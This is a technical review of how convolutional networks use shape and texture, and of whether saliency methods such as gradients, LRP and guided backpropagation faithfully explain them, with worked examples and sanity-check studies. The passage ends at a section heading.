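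Shuffling 36 tiles did by far the most damage to every network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after this shuffle. Heavy reliance on local shape is therefore not a fixed property of the architecture. (Modern training may also include image changes that resemble shuffled tiles, as the authors point out, which would make this particular test easier.)

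The comparison between shape and texture is less secure, because the alterations weren't equally strong. By the paper's measurements, shuffling 36 tiles left only about 18% of the edge structure, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when about half of the texture remained. It might have lost much more if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle disrupted shape. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that texture dominates, but it doesn't measure how much each cue matters on a common scale.

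The large drop between nine tiles and 36 also doesn't show that a network uses configuration. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the first case and 37 in the second. Consider a network like BagNet-33, which uses only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. A patch survives the shuffle if it lies entirely within one tile, so its centre can be at only 75 − 33 + 1 = 43 of the 75 positions in each direction. The share of intact patches is

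(43/75)² ≈ 33% with nine tiles, and (5/37)² ≈ 2% with 36 tiles.

A network with no information about how its patches are arranged would therefore probably handle the first shuffle and fail at the second, much as the basic ResNet-50 did. Like Baker's result, this one suggests that standard networks depend on pieces of outline. It also gives a rough size for the pieces, a few dozen pixels across.

Shuffling photographs in nine tiles hardly reduced people's accuracy, although scrambling silhouettes had reduced it to 28%. A shuffled photograph still contains whole heads, wheels and patches of fur, which are enough to choose among 16 categories. So people don't need global shape for this task, and matching their accuracy, as CLIP nearly does, doesn't show that a network uses global shape.

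The features a classifier relies on also depend on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, medical images made it more dependent on colour, and aerial and satellite images made it more dependent on texture. Many classes in aerial and satellite images, such as fields and residential areas, have a typical surface pattern but no typical outline.

### Global shape in newer networks

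A network that prefers shape to texture, a preference researchers call shape bias, doesn't necessarily use the whole outline, because local contour is also a kind of shape. Efforts to produce configural processing by making networks more like the brain have had little success. In 2022, AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* reported on work by James Elder of York University and a colleague in which such changes to training and architecture didn't produce configural processing. *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* raises the same problem with networks that have a shape bias. It proposes training a standard network alongside a second one that receives only small regions, with a loss function that separates local from global processing.

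Texture bias remains in dispute. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) still describe networks as more biased towards texture than people are. They rendered 120,000 images of three-dimensional objects with substituted textures, from many viewpoints, with and without shading and shadows. These images contain shape cues inside the outline as well as along it, and people classified the objects much better than networks did. But substituted textures put cues in conflict, so Burgert's distinction between the cues a network follows when they conflict and the cues it needs applies here too.

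The experiments suggest that standard networks trained to label photographs can usually do so from medium-sized pieces, and that they seldom learn relations that carry over to new figures. They don't establish that convolutional networks have no access to global shape. A small network trained on circles and squares will probably use corners and curves if position and mass don't reveal the class, but a perfect score on moved figures won't show that it does.

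The most encouraging results for global shape come from a different kind of training, in which models learn from sequences of views of natural environments and information about how the observer moved. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* tested such models on a task where people and models had to pick the odd one out among images of objects. Standard vision models do considerably worse than people on this benchmark, but the multi-view models matched the 350 participants without any training on the task. They also predicted which images people would get wrong and how long people would take. To relate several views of a scene, a model has to represent how its parts are arranged in space, which learning a label such as "square" does not require.

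## Saliency maps when the rule is known

A saliency map can be ambiguous evidence of whether a network uses corners, a whole outline or just the position of mass. If the map marks the edges of a square, the network may respond to edges, or the method may mark edges for almost any network. Testing the method on models with a known rule can separate these explanations, and the simplest such models are small enough to work out by hand.

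### A model that measures only the centroid

Take a row of ten pixels, numbered 1 to 10, and write f(k) for the brightness of pixel k. With a total mass of M, the model outputs the centroid:

c = Σ k · f(k) / M

Brightening pixel k changes both the sum on top and the mass below, so the gradient follows from the quotient rule:

∂c/∂f(k) = (k · M − Σ j · f(j)) / M² = (k − c) / M

Light added to the right of the centroid shifts it to the right, and the shift grows with the light's distance from the centroid. The more mass the image has, the less a single pixel shifts the centroid.

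For a white bar at pixels 6, 7 and 8, the mass is 3 and the centroid is 7:

```
Pixel                    1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9    10
Brightness               0     0     0     0     0     1     1     1     0     0
Gradient             -2.00 -1.67 -1.33 -1.00 -0.67 -0.33  0.00  0.33  0.67  1.00
Gradient times input     0     0     0     0     0 -0.33  0.00  0.33     0     0
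```

The gradient is accurate. If pixel 10 brightens by 0.1, the centroid moves from 7 to 22/3.1, or about 7.10, as the gradient of 1 predicts. The gradient also forms a ramp that crosses zero at the centroid, which gives a fair idea of the rule.

Gradient times input, by contrast, marks both ends of the bar and leaves the middle at zero, so a viewer would probably conclude that the model detects edges. The model contains no edge filter, but its map looks like an edge map because the bar is only three pixels wide. On a five-pixel bar, the values would form a ramp of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, while an edge detector would leave the three inner pixels at zero.

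The same thing happens in two dimensions. For the nine-pixel triangle with rows of 1, 3 and 5 white pixels, gradient times input for the centroid's height is −0.16 at the tip, −0.05 at each pixel in the middle row and +0.06 at each pixel in the bottom row. In a map of the absolute values, the tip is more than twice as bright as any other pixel. It stands out only because it is farthest from the centroid, but the map looks like good evidence that the model recognises triangles by their top corner.

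The values of gradient times input also don't reflect the centroid, which is the only thing the model measures. A bar at pixels 2, 3 and 4 gets the same three values, −1/3, 0 and 1/3, although the output has dropped from 7 to 3. The values always sum to zero, because multiplying every pixel by the same factor doesn't move the centroid.

### A linear score for position

A simpler model for sorting bars by position uses a weighted sum:

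s = Σ (k − 5.5) · f(k)

The middle of the row is at 5.5, so the score is positive when the mass lies mostly to the right and negative when it lies mostly to the left. The gradient at pixel k is k − 5.5, whatever the image shows. (An image optimised to maximise this score would be black on the left half and white on the right.)

For the bar at pixels 6, 7 and 8, gradient times input is 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. These values add up to the score, 4.5. In the map, the right end of the bar is now five times as bright as the left end, and the middle is no longer zero. If the bar moves to pixels 3, 4 and 5, the values become −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and the left end stands out instead.

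The two models are related by s = M · (c − 5.5). So on every image that contains any light, a classifier that checks whether the centroid is above 5.5 would give the same label as one that checks whether the linear score is above zero. Yet one map suggests a detector for both edges and the other a detector for the right edge. Knowing the label of every image is therefore not enough to determine the map, which also depends on the formula that produces the score.

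### Credit that belongs to the biases

Adding a constant of 10 to the linear score raises the first bar's score from 4.5 to 14.5, but the three pixel values still add up to 4.5. The remaining 10 is a bias that doesn't come from any pixel.

Some methods distribute this remainder among the pixels anyway. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output and divides each unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic version gives the same map as gradient times input. With biases, a version that passes all the credit to the pixels has to scale up their shares. Here it would multiply them by 14.5/4.5, giving about 1.6, 4.8 and 8.1.

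This can go badly wrong when the pixels nearly cancel. Suppose only pixels 5 and 6 are bright, with values of 0.98 and 1. They contribute −0.49 and +0.50, a total of 0.01, but the score is 10.01. To account for the whole score, the method has to multiply both contributions by 1,001, which gives roughly −490 and +500. Practical versions add a small constant to the divisor to prevent such large values, but the other 10 points of the score still don't come from the pixels.

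A more transparent option is to treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The extra input then receives the 10, and the researcher can print that number next to the map. Another option is to explain only the difference between the image's score and the score of a baseline image, such as a black one. In a linear model, the bias appears in both scores and cancels. The choice of baseline affects the map, and some baselines don't work with some models. A black image can't be the baseline for a model that computes a centroid, because its centroid is 0/0.

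The biases can account for the whole output. The simplified nine-pixel network described earlier correctly estimated a pulse's radius as 1. Its gradient times input is −12 at pixel 4, +12 at pixel 5, and 1, 2 and −3 at pixels 6, 7 and 8. These values sum to zero, so the full estimate of 1 comes from the biases.

The map is also misleading about location. The network finds the radius from the gap at the right edge of the pulse, between pixels 5 and 6. The unit at that edge outputs zero, so ReLU passes no gradient through it. The map's two largest values lie inside the pulse and come from a neighbouring unit that measures no change in brightness.

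### Grey circles and guided backpropagation

Researchers can also know part of a trained network's rule if the task can be solved in only one way. In the grey-circle task from *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy gave each of the three classes several separate ranges of grey. One class contained circles with a brightness of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 or 210 to 240, so no single cutoff between dark and light could work.

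The images were 128 pixels wide. The circles had a radius of 16 to 42 pixels, and each image had 50 to 70 distracting squares. The researchers trained a large and a small convolutional network on 250,000 images, and then trained both architectures on a version with shuffled pixels:

| Network | Original images | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| Small | 91.7% | 84.5% |

The base rate was 35.3%, so all four networks must have used the grey level. The two networks that saw an intact circle reached 98.2% and 91.7% accuracy, and the small network reached 84.5% when the pixels were shuffled. Shuffling lowered the large network's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so an intact circle helps but is hardly necessary.

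A good map should therefore mark the inside of the circle. Guided backpropagation tends to emphasise edges whether or not they matter, so Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy changed it. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a collection, on small patches of the training images. Instead of asking how the output f changes when a single pixel brightens, they added a small amount α of one such pattern p to the image I and calculated

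∂f(I + αp)/∂α

They removed the negative paths through the network, as guided backpropagation does. They then took the largest result over several scales for each pixel and interpolated the values between. In the examples they show, the new map marks the interior of the circle.

For an ordinary gradient, the derivative above is the sum of the pixel gradients in the patch, each multiplied by the pattern's value there. If the pattern is nearly uniform, this amounts to blurring the gradient map. Blurring could also spread marks from a circle's edge into its interior, so the method needs a control, such as a network that uses only the outline. The paper reports no such control, and it describes the maps as successful on "many" test images, not all.

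The paper's other figure is more convincing. It plots the average response of individual channels against the brightness of the circle, and shows that each channel responds to particular ranges of grey. This measures the dependence on brightness directly, without having to attribute the response to particular pixels.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy could reject the first map because they already knew what the network had to use. If they had not known the rule, the ring around the circle would have looked like a good explanation.

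### A digit next to a meaningless patch

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a test called BlockMNIST to examine the plain gradient. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

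A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions, which is good evidence that the networks used only the digit. But the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the patch.

The researchers suspected that the gradient marks every place where a digit could appear, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradient then marked the digit and mostly did not mark the patch. The two experiments differed in whether digits had ever appeared in the patch's half of the image. The patch was the same in both, so its edges can't have caused the problem.

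Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified data. Each image is a list of d blocks. One block in the first half contains the signal that determines the class, and all other blocks contain only weak noise. They show that a very wide network with one hidden ReLU layer has an ideal solution whose gradient is equally large on all d/2 blocks where the signal can occur and zero on the others. With ten blocks, the map highlights five equally, although only one contains the signal. Trained networks of this kind behaved as predicted.

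The map is correct in the sense that drawing part of a digit over the patch would change the score, and the gradient measures the effect of small, hypothetical changes. The centroid's gradient was large on distant black pixels for the same reason. According to the paper's appendix, the result seems natural in hindsight, but a marked patch is misleading because people use these maps to find the parts of the actual image that led to the label.

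Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the simplified data without noise, because every block except the one with the signal is zero. It helps less in BlockMNIST, because the patch contains bright lines. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline image to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. It also marked the patch, as did LRP, guided backpropagation and two other methods. LRP sometimes marked only the patch.

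Gradients did much better on adversarially trained networks, which learn from images with small changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible. Their maps marked the digit and suppressed the patch, even when the digit's position varied. In a second test, the researchers retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. The pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for adversarially trained networks, but for standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, those with the smallest gradients were more useful when less than about 40% of the image remained.

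This is the paper's best defence of plain gradients, but it applies to an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training changes what a network learns, so a clear map of the retrained network doesn't show what the original was doing. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images in these experiments.

### Moved and rotated tetrominoes

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested sixteen explanation methods using two tetrominoes (figures made of four equal squares), one shaped like a T and the other like an L. They made 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each version of the task. The background was either independent noise at every pixel, noise blurred into smooth patches, or a photograph.

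In the simplest task, the T is always near the top left and the L near the bottom right. As with the stars and moons, a network can solve it by location alone. The benchmark counts both places as correct in every image, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score on this task whether the map reveals a rule about shape or position.

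A harder task moves the figures at random and rotates them by multiples of 90 degrees. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

| Task | Network | Independent noise | Smooth noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed places | Linear | 89.7% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Fixed places | Convolutional | 90.1% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Moved and rotated | Fully connected | 88.9% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
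| Moved and rotated | Convolutional | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

(The figures were much fainter in the task with fixed places, so the rows for the two tasks aren't comparable.)

One score for the maps is the share of importance that falls on the figure's pixels. Another is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange the map into the true figure, which penalises importance more the further it lies from the figure. As controls, the researchers scored random maps, the image itself, and two edge filters, none of which use the network.

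For moved and rotated figures on smooth noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge filter, beat nearly all sixteen methods. This is damaging because the filter would produce the same map for a network that sorted the images by mass. But Clark and colleagues advise caution about this task because, to get all networks past 80% accuracy, they had to make the figures stand out strongly, which also makes them easy for an edge filter to find. Maps for the convolutional network mostly scored well on this task compared with those for other networks and tasks.

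Smooth noise lowered the scores of most methods. The paper attributes this to suppressor variables, inputs that contain no information about the class but help a network remove noise from other inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example. One pixel contains a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and another contains only the noise, x₂ = d. The model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so both look equally important.

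XAI-TRIS would count the mark on the second pixel, x₂, as an error, since it defines an important pixel as one that is statistically related to the class. That definition is sensible for a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan indicates a disease, but wrong for finding out what a network computes. The model does use x₂, since changing x₂ would change its output. Some of the "false positives" on smooth noise may therefore correctly show that the network compares a figure with its background.

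Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method that removes such marks. It approximates the network near the given image with a linear model, then measures how strongly each pixel varies with that model's output across similar training images. In the example, x₂ is unrelated to the output s, so it gets a score of zero. The method clearly beat the other explanation methods for moved and rotated figures, but on smooth noise it was no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. The filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

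The researchers tuned the settings of every method by comparing its maps with the true answers on separate images. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but nobody can tune a method this way when the network's rule is unknown.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A newer experiment asked directly whether maps change when the learned rule changes. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third there were no watermarks. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a network scores a random dog higher for "dog" than a random cat:

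| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with half of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network's score fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so it had been using the watermark as a shortcut. If saliency maps reveal shortcuts, this network's maps should highlight the watermark much more strongly than the other networks' maps.

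All five saliency methods tested, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, marked the watermark strongly for every network, even the one that had never seen it in training. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance, and the training set explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a Laplace filter.

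Marking the watermark wasn't entirely wrong for the third network, though, because the watermark did lower its score, from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the test images had one. The researchers also took the absolute value of every map, which removes the difference between a watermark that pushes the score towards "dog" and one that merely disturbs it. The first network might have stood out more if they had kept the signs. But many published maps also discard the signs, and the experiment shows how little such maps can reveal about a shortcut.

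Clark and colleagues also found that the methods gave watermarks much less importance when small numbers stood for bright pixels and large numbers for dark ones. The linear position score shows how this can happen. With 0 for white and 1 for black, the same model can be written as s = Σ (5.5 − k) · g(k), where g is the new pixel value. The bar at pixels 6, 7 and 8 still scores 4.5. Gradient times input is now zero on the whole bar, because the bar's pixels are zero. On the black pixels, it is 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 to the left of the bar, and −3.5 and −4.5 to the right. All the importance has moved from the bar to the background, although the rule and the picture are the same.

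### Choosing the true map

Every benchmark needs a correct map to compare with, and choosing one is difficult even for a linear rule. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tables of numbers, multiplies each weight by the input's difference from its average, then ignores the sign and divides by the total. For the linear position score, the multiplication gives credit to black pixels. Suppose a three-pixel bar is equally likely to start at any of its eight possible places. Pixel 3 is bright in three of the eight images, so its average is 0.375. When the bar is at pixels 6, 7 and 8, pixel 3 is black but gets −2.5 · (0 − 0.375), or about 0.94. Pixel 7, in the middle of the bar, gets the same amount, 1.5 · (1 − 0.375).

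It is reasonable to give a dark pixel on the left some importance, because it is evidence that the bar is on the right. Gradient times input can't do this, because it gives every input of zero a score of zero. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this weakness in a set of small, hand-built networks. In one network, an input of zero is meaningful, like a heart rate of zero in a medical record, and a good method should give it some importance. Building the networks by hand avoids the doubt about whether a trained network learned the intended rule.

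*ShapBPT* (2026) removes that doubt in a different way, by replacing the classifier in one experiment with a formula that returns the share of an object's pixels that are still visible. Every pixel of the object is equally important to this formula, so the correct saliency map is a solid silhouette. But because the formula measures mass, a saliency method that does well on it may do badly on a network that detects corners.

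Some benchmarks for trained networks assume that a correct saliency map highlights the whole object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape's pixels as the ground truth. The paper explains that this wouldn't work for ordinary photographs, where a network may rely on the background. The assumption is also doubtful for plain shapes, because AlexNet could apparently classify squares by short pieces of outline. An accurate map of such a network would leave most of a filled square dark.

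Testing the trained network itself is safer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) singles out FunnyBirds as a notable advance. FunnyBirds is a set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings, some of which determine the class. Experimenters can intervene on a part and measure how the network's output changes, so they learn which parts matter from the network's behaviour rather than from the design of the picture.

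The baseline against which a saliency map is judged matters as much as knowing the true rule. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for maps of networks that detect AI-generated images, but notes that several methods beat random maps when the task is to classify objects. It argues that random maps are too easy to beat, and that a method should have to beat the best trivial map, such as one that always marks the centre.

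For white shapes on a black background, the best trivial map is the image itself, which puts 100% of its importance on the shape. Gradient times input does the same for any model with a non-zero map, because every black pixel gets zero. This includes the centroid model, the linear position score and even a network with random weights. A map that stays within the outline of a white square is therefore no evidence that the network recognised a square.

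## Saliency maps of untrained networks

An outline in a saliency map may reflect what the network learned, or it may be an artefact. Training changes only the weights, so one way to check is to compute the same kind of map for an untrained network with the same architecture and see whether the outline still appears.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They applied the tests to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and to small networks trained on MNIST digits or on similar pictures of clothes.

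### Random weights

The first test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until every weight is random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

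In a variant, the researchers randomised a single layer and left the others as they were.

The comparison of the maps used four measures. Two were Spearman correlations, one on the signed values and one on the absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, contrasts and correlations of small windows. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. Comparing real maps with random noise gave values within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

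The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and neither did those from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For one X-ray, from a contest in estimating children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a random one were virtually indistinguishable.

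For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. A bird in the photograph stayed visible in the maps after many layers had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This difference can be large. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white and the rest are black, and two networks have unrelated gradients, with positive and negative values equally likely. The expected Spearman correlation between their gradient-times-input maps is about 0.98 for the absolute values and zero for the signed values. The 0.98 comes entirely from the image, because the black pixels make both maps zero in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied images by random numbers, especially for images with many black pixels.

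### Random labels

The second test keeps the training procedure the same but shuffles the labels of the training images. The network trains until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it can do only by memorising them. On new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
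|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected regions |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, outline stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed somewhat, still marked the digit |

The results for random labels are harder to interpret. A network that has memorised the labels of thousands of digits must tell the digits apart by their pixels, so a map that marks the digit may be correct. But such a map doesn't show that the network learned what distinguishes a 3 from other digits.

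### How a random filter draws edges

To explain the outlines, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single three-by-three filter. The network's output is the sum of the filter's results after ReLU:

S = Σ ReLU(h(i, j)), where h(i, j) = Σ w(k, l) · f(i + k, j + l)

Here f is the image, w is the filter, and k and l run from −1 to 1. Each pixel contributes to nine neighbouring filter outputs, with a different weight each time. ReLU blocks the negative ones, so the gradient adds up only the weights for the outputs that remain:

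∂S/∂f(i, j) = Σ w(k, l) · a(i − k, j − l)

The value of a is 1 where the filter's output is zero or positive ("on") and 0 where it is negative ("off"). (The paper has plus signs in this formula, which is correct if the filter is flipped in both directions.)

The gradient depends on the brightness f only through the filter's on-off pattern. In a uniform area, the filter is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern can change, and the gradient changes with it.

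A strip of pixels shows this with three arbitrary weights: 3 for the left neighbour, −4 for the pixel itself and 2 for the right neighbour. The background has a brightness of 1 and continues past both ends of the strip. The bar has a brightness of 3:

```
Pixel            1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10   11
Brightness       1    1    1    3    3    3    3    3    1    1    1
Filter output    1    1    5   -3    3    3    3   -1    7    1    1
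On (1), off (0)  1    1    1    0    1    1    1    0    1    1    1
Gradient         1    1   -2    5   -1    1   -2    5   -1    1    1
```

The gradient is 1 in both the background and the middle of the bar, although the bar is three times as bright. It varies only around the bar's two ends, so a map of it looks like the output of an edge detector, even though the filter is untrained.

The map is still accurate. Brightening pixel 4 by 0.1 raises the network's output by 0.5, as the gradient of 5 predicts. This network responds to edges, unlike the centroid model, whose map marked the ends of a bar even though the model had no edge filter. But the network is untrained, so it did not learn to respond to edges.

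Edges can appear in the saliency map only if the filter has both positive and negative weights. If all the weights are positive, the filter is active everywhere and the gradient is constant, even at edges. The network then measures only the total mass, apart from border effects. But if positive and negative weights are equally likely, nine random weights all have the same sign with a probability of only 1 in 256.

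Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers. However, they found that the plain gradient changes when a deep network's weights are random, so the outline doesn't always remain. One reason is that their small network adds up all its filter outputs with the same positive weight, while a normal network gives some of them negative weights, so the edges from different filters can cancel.

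SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, brings some edges back. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad's maps change enough to pass the weight test but end up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Guided backpropagation removes the negative values that would cancel the positive ones. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyzed a network with one convolution layer, ReLU and a dense output layer, with random weights in both layers. They proved that with enough filters, the guided map is approximately the input image, whichever class score it is meant to explain.

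The mechanism is visible in a patch of two pixels, with the left one white and the right one black, written (1, 0). Suppose the network has the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive result on this patch, so ReLU blocks the others. The two methods then give:

- **Plain gradient:** (1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)
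- **Guided backpropagation:** (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

The guided map has recovered the patch, apart from a factor of two. For the patch (0, 1), the same filters give (0, 2).

In a network with random weights, the cancellation isn't exact, so the plain gradient looks like noise. For guided backpropagation, the average over many filters with weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation c is proportional to

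c / √(2π) · y / ‖y‖

where y is the patch and ‖y‖ its length as a list of numbers. The result points in the direction of the patch itself. Another class has different output weights, but about half of them are still positive, so the average is the same.

Small filters are essential for a guided map to look like the input, because each covers only a few pixel values, and recovering fewer values takes fewer random filters. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters returned a clearer image than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. A random fully connected network is therefore much less likely to produce a guided map that looks like the input.

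In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The first layer of VGG-16 responds mainly to edges, and later layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues found that the guided map still barely depended on the class. When they slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", the plain gradient changed greatly but the guided map hardly changed. Randomising only the dense layers also made little difference to the guided map.

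But the convolution layers did affect the map. The map from the random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of the picture, while the map from the trained one kept only some parts. Adebayo and colleagues' statement that some methods are independent of the model is therefore too strong for guided backpropagation. Its map shows what the convolution layers let through, but hardly anything about how the network uses that information to choose a class.

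Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the result to other methods that discard negative values, including a common version of LRP. They also tried removing weights from VGG-16 instead of randomising them. When they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, for example, the maps lost much of their content. So these methods react to some changes in the weights, but randomising the weights preserves the picture.

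### The choice of task

A saliency method can work correctly and still produce similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. In MNIST, the digit is the only object in the image, so a correct map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a map of the untrained network may mark it too.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which images the test uses. They therefore built tasks for which the correct map should differ from that of a random network:

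- **Half digits:** the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- **Digits with shapes:** each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs:** each image combined an object from one group of five classes with an object from another group, and only the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

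On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. When the image contained two objects, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked the one that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

The evidence consists of example pictures, with no similarity scores. Results on other tasks are less favourable. In BlockMNIST, for example, both methods marked a meaningless patch next to the digit. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore training. That doesn't make the method reliable on ordinary photographs, where a viewer may be unable to tell the maps of trained and random networks apart.

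### What randomising the top layers leaves intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the weight test, but blurring the regions that their maps mark most strongly changes the network's output more than blurring those marked by gradient methods.

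One explanation is that noisy maps score well on the weight test. SSIM is close to zero when two maps are unrelated, so a method that draws new random dots every time gets an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which lowers their similarity scores however well they describe the network.

The procedure also leaves much of the network unchanged at first. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a correct map should leave the grass dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so similar maps were appropriate.

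Strong responses from the lower layers tend to dominate even after the layers above become random. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a unit with random weights, and one group's responses are ten times as strong. Ignoring signs, the weaker group has the larger total effect in only about 6% of random draws of the weights. But Zheng and colleagues doubt that this explains the maps, because starting from only the weakest tenth of the active units in a high layer gave nearly the same picture as starting from the strongest tenth.

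These objections apply mainly to the early steps. They don't explain why a guided map still shows the object when every layer is random, but Nie and colleagues' proof does. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Newer versions of the test

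*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs. One averages maps over noisy copies of the input, so that noise affects the score less. The other avoids similarity measures and checks whether the map becomes more complex after all the weights are randomized. This should help with noise, but a random network's map need not be complex. For example, if the input is a plain white square, guided backpropagation can return a plain white square.

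How much a saliency map appears to change after randomisation still depends on the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a small transformer on medical images, one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation between the patches was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their order is reversed.

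In tests of a weather model, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the trained network with networks given five sets of random weights, and also compares the random networks with each other. The random networks' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's maps, so training had affected the maps. The same comparison would help with white shapes on black. A correlation of 0.98 between a trained and a random network is little evidence of failure until we know whether two random networks would also score 0.98.

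Some variants of the randomisation test also check whether the map depends on the image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers, but also shuffles the image's pixels, which should change the map. An edge detector would easily pass the shuffling test, because its output depends only on the image.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

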